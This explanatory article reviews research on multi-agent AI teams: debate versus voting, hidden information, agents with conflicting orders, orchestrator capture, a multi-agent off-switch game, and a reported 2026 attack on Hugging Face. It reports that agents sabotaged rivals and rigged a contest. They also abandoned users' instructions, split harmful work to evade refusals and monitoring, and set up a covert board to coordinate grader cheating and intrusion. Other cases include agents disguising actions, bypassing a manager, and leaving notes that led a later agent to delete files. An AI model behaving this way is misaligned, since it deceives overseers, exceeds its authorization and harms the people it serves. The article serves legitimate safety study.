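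Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

Accuracy can still matter more than diversity when one model checks another. If both are wrong about a share *p* of false claims, the share that both accept is

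*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 20%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this share from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving *p* instead lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families. They inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

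### Whether debate improves on a vote

Agents could try to correct shared errors by discussing their answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reports the results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed, in which five agents did better by voting immediately than by debating first. The paper also offers a mathematical explanation.

In the model, an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose an agent has six points for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then hears five answers from agents with the same belief and, for each one, adds a point to that answer's tally. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the tally becomes nine to six, which is still 60%. A single debate can move the agent's belief either way, but the expected belief stays the same, so the belief is what mathematicians call a martingale.

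Debate can therefore make a group less accurate even when each agent stays as accurate as before. If debate leads independent agents to all give the same answer, voting no longer helps, and the group is right only as often as one agent.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found this loss of independence in groups of three copies of small open models. They compared agents that debated with agents that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. After twelve rounds, on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three debaters were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three agents that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

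After shorter debates of three rounds, two models were about one percentage point more accurate than in an immediate vote, and the third showed no clear gain. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than when each reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Agreement among all three is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right after a debate than when the agents have not talked.

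Agents often seemed to settle on a new answer before working out why. Batra and colleagues interrupted one model just after it had read the other agents' messages and made it answer immediately. When the model went on to change its answer, this immediate answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone.

Choi's theorem assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If agents can recognize a good argument, debate can help. Choi and colleagues showed this by preventing agents from abandoning a right answer. With one model, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for a vote without debate. But the method requires knowing the right answer. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the majority, they scored 75%, still below the vote without debate.

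Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, specify that debate should beat a majority vote when it gains more right answers, either from a minority or through the discussion itself, than it loses from the majority. Suppose a vote is right on 80% of questions, and a minority has the right answer on another 12%. A debate that adopts half of those minority answers gains six percentage points. If it also overturns 5% of the vote's right answers, it loses four points, for a net gain of two. If it overturns 10%, it loses eight, for a net loss of two.

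With one small model, four debating agents averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers with a matched computing budget. Most of debate's advantage came from 60 moral questions, on which it scored 50% and voting scored 30%. Without those questions, the advantage is less than one percentage point.

Changing how agents debate may help more. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started debates with a more varied set of answers and trained agents to state their confidence accurately and consider other agents' confidence. These methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions.

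Discussion also narrows the range of opinions on questions with no correct answer. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 copies of a small model different personas and positions on contested topics. The agents' positions converged even when they worked alone, with variance falling 44% over ten rounds. In 98 of 108 comparisons, agents that talked to each other ended up with less variance than agents that worked alone. Special prompts mostly delayed the convergence by about a round.

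### Facts that only one agent knows

In most debate experiments, every agent starts with the same information. A vote is much less useful when each agent knows something different. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate people. All four know that two towns are ready to take evacuees and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a third place, North Hill. One agent also knows that the river level is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, but together they do. The other two agents' facts together rule out the tunnel to the second town, leaving North Hill.

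Anthropic ran a similar test in which four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or investments, and then voted. The facts they all knew favored the worse option. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models were misled by the shared facts and chose it 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

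Anthropic reports that results improved with model intelligence, but the large gap between Mythos 5 and the rest looks more like a jump than a steady trend. Li and colleagues found that a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well its groups did. Across 15 models, groups averaged 30% accuracy, compared with 81% for a single agent with all the facts. People had the same difficulty on three of these tasks. Human groups were right 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for individuals with all the facts.

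The agents failed mainly because they didn't share all the facts they had. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything at the start, accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding an agent that only summarized the discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 24%, because it could not summarize facts that no agent had mentioned. An orchestrator might therefore do better to ask each worker for everything it knows before any of them proposes an answer.

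A less demanding procedure also worked well. GPT-4.1 groups scored 80% after each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

### Why more trust is not the answer

Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter can help a group use hidden facts, but it also makes the group easier to deceive. Anthropic tested how easily agents are deceived by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 continued to choose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

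Suppose a group hears a report that would overturn its decision, and nobody can confirm the report. If the group accepts such reports 30% of the time, it decides correctly 30% of the time when the report is true and 70% of the time when it is a lie. Raising the acceptance rate to 80% changes these figures to 80% and 20%. If half the reports are true, the group is right 50% of the time at any acceptance rate.

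To improve in both situations, agents have to believe true reports more often than lies. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, which suggests that this is possible. But different habits help in each test. An agent can expose the lying scout by comparing the scout's reports with the others', but if it rejected every report that lacked majority support, it would also reject the hidden facts.

A source's past reliability could help agents decide when to trust it. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced agents more than a professional title did. But Anthropic notes that agents do not yet have reputations to lose or colleagues who remember them.

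### Agents with incompatible orders

Agents with conflicting orders cannot all carry them out, even if they share information. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to convert the same Python program into a different language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 four-hour trials for each model. With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work.

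Anthropic classified a conflict as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest were unsettled when time ran out. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while most with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours.

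These categories describe only how a conflict ended. In some runs, Mythos agents shut the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, and that they can act forcefully sooner. Limiting what each agent could do on the server might have prevented some damage, but the orders would still have conflicted.

In many of the successful truces, agents apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a human to intervene. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

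## Capture of AI agent teams, through the orchestrator or through peers

The people who run a team of AI agents can lose control of it if someone takes over the orchestrator and uses its authority over the workers, or if a behavior spreads from agent to agent with nobody in charge. Spread among peers contributed to an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

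### Control through the orchestrator

A worker that sees only its own part of a job may not know what the whole job is for. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 exploited this in an espionage campaign. The group had Claude divide the work into tasks that each looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. As a result, agents that might have refused the whole job did the parts, and Anthropic's monitoring failed.

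GTG-1002 controlled its team from the start, but an outsider may be able to take over someone else's team. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests showing that outside content can misdirect AI agents, and an orchestrator that reads such content is exposed too.

The damage a captured orchestrator can do depends on its authority, the workers' access rights and their trust in its messages. Suppose a team handles a company's bills and one worker sends the payments. If the orchestrator can only propose payments, a person can still stop a false one. If it can order them directly, the worker's access rights limit the loss. A worker that can pay only approved suppliers cannot send money to anyone else, even if ordered to. Within that limit, the loss depends on whether the worker checks unusual orders or obeys them.

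Refusals protect a team less if the orchestrator can try another worker. If ten workers each refuse a harmful order 90% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one obeys is 65%. Copies of one model would probably tend to refuse the same orders, which lowers that chance, but if one copy obeys an order, the others may too.

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. The distinction is hard to apply when someone has captured the orchestrator, because its orders still come from the legitimate source. A worker agent then has to judge the order by its content or ask somebody outside the chain of command.

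### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case involving agents that had no orchestrator. OpenAI was testing how well several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system.

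The first such message dates from a training run in May. OpenAI erased the message board in early July while repairing the system. The people running the repair did not know what the board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. By 8 July, agents had built a new one.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

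Most of the agents on the board seem to have been stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automatic grader would also check their methods. They hoped to find clues about the grader at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's grader did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

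Some agents became leaders although nobody had appointed them. One agent with a large remaining budget took over an earlier agent's notes and sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Other agents took the lead in coordinating the attack.

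### How much the agents influenced one another

Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. Many recognized that it was outside their task, including one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model classify their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not check the classifications in detail.

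| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labor | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

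Most of these agents therefore joined at least partly because the attack seemed useful for cheating, which they already wanted to do, although the people running the test did not share that aim. Their peers gave them the opportunity and the methods, and sometimes a justification. In the cockroach experiment, by contrast, robots drew the insects into a shelter they usually avoid.

Some episodes look more like capture within the group. One agent had paused because it recognized that it had no authorization to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Agents also persuaded others to run experiments that would probably cause those others to fail their own tasks. One agent agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to, although it still had a very large budget.

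Peers could also restrain one another. An agent that wanted to email a dataset's owner asked the board for consent and complied when another agent vetoed the idea. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature can show who sent an order, but not whether the sender was authorized to give it.

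### Why agents obeyed their peers

OpenAI believes the unauthorized collaboration began when models generalized from training in which agents were allowed to work together. In its account, OpenAI does not specify what kind of training this was, but Anderson reports that the company thinks training agents to serve an orchestrator played an important role in making them defer to other agents.

Training agents to work in a hierarchy could plausibly make them easier to capture when they have no hierarchy. A worker in training earns rewards by following another agent's instructions. If nearly all of those instructions are legitimate, the worker has little reason to learn to tell its orchestrator's orders from a stranger's.

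There is still little evidence for this explanation. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, but so did elaborate cheating. A better test would compare models that differ only in whether they had trained as workers. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the causes in training, though one researcher told them that training to collaborate might explain why agents treated one another's requests as instructions.

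Developers are unlikely to abandon such training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would train models to delegate and coordinate, because parallel work saves time and because predefined roles are too rigid. OpenAI's response is to add training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

It is also unclear how much the message board changed the agents' behavior. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small and unusual group. Their readiness to join an attack is weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond to the same messages.

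The records have weaknesses too. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. It also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though the disguises the researchers found were small tests.

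The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure there could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that also coordinated on a German programming site, but it is a brief AI-generated summary.

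### When each agent accepts correction but the group does not

A group of AI agents might not let a human stop it, even if each agent would do so on its own. The argument starts from a model of one agent, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), in which an agent that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to let that person switch it off.

Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10. If it acts at once, it expects to gain 2 points. If it waits for a person who approves good plans and stops bad ones, it expects to gain 6. If the person decides wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4 points, which is still better than acting at once. But an agent that is 95% sure the plan is good expects 9 points from acting and only 7.5 from waiting for this person.

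Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to several agents, each of which can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. They define corrigibility at two levels:

- An agent is *individually corrigible* if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off, given that all the other agents are off.
- A group is *corrigible* if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, and if waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every agent in every equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

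In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. Both agents want the firm to profit. Each expects the firm to earn 0.48 if only its own campaign runs and to lose 0.48 if only the other's runs. If both run, the firm gives 40% of its budget to the first and 60% to the second. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. Each cell gives the profit the first agent expects, then the profit the second expects.

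| | Second launches | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own, because when the other is off it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But if the second agent launches, the first expects to lose 0.18 by waiting and only 0.10 by launching. Waiting would let the manager run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to be the worst outcome. The second agent also prefers to launch if the first does, because it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting.

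It is also unstable for both agents to wait, because the first would gain slightly by launching (0.41 against 0.39), and the second would then launch too. The only equilibrium is for both to bypass the manager.

The result does not depend on the individual preference for waiting being so small. By the paper's formula, both agents launching would still be an equilibrium with any number between 0.3 and 0.5 in place of 0.48. Above 0.5, the agents would no longer be individually corrigible.

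An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a simpler example. Two countries' cyber-defense agents each get 6 points if both wait and 3 if both act, but an agent that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Each will therefore act if it expects the other to, even though both would be better off if both waited.

Corrigibility does carry over to the group if the total profit is the sum of the profits from separate actions. The second campaign then earns the same amount whether the first agent waits or launches, so its earnings cannot affect the first agent's choice. The researchers prove this for any number of agents.

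Their model shows that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group, but not how often this happens with real agents. In the model, agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not learn from one another. If they could communicate, they might agree to wait, or to go ahead together. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes changing an agent's goal so that any agents it creates also accept correction, as do any agents they create. That could help when an orchestrator creates its own workers, but it would not by itself remove the advertising agents' reason to launch first.

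### Does safety carry over from members to groups?

Anderson claims more broadly that safety properties often fail to carry over from agents to groups, though the support varies by property. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility can fail to carry over, and the GTG-1002 case shows the same for monitoring. A group may also have dangerous abilities that its members lack, since Wijk and colleagues believe the agents on the message board reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

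The evidence that bad behavior spreads easily between agents is more mixed. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues as finding that such spread is currently easy to mitigate. They gave one of six coding agents a belief and instructions to spread it, and used another model to make those instructions more persuasive over many rounds. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agents did not adopt the belief that AI should dominate humans, but Gemini 3 Flash agents did. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them.

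That warning might not have worked as well on the message board. The planted beliefs were unrelated to the agents' coding tasks, whereas the messages about the grader offered help with a problem the agents were already trying to solve.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results for agents that work one after another. The researchers used instructions to give one agent a harmful aim that it could not yet carry out, then tested whether a later agent with normal instructions would carry it out after reading the first agent's notes. In one scenario, the first agent lacked permission to delete files, so it left a note describing a folder as a security risk. A later agent that had permission deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating guides.

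When the first agent's instructions stated the harmful aim explicitly, the aim passed to the later agent and succeeded in 58% of runs. When the instructions described only what the agent valued, the rate was 18%. In a separate comparison, an AI auditor that checked the notes cut the success rate from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory tool cut it to 11%, and some runs still succeeded because agents left notes in ordinary files instead. Restricting what one agent can do therefore gives limited protection if that agent can leave instructions for another with more access.
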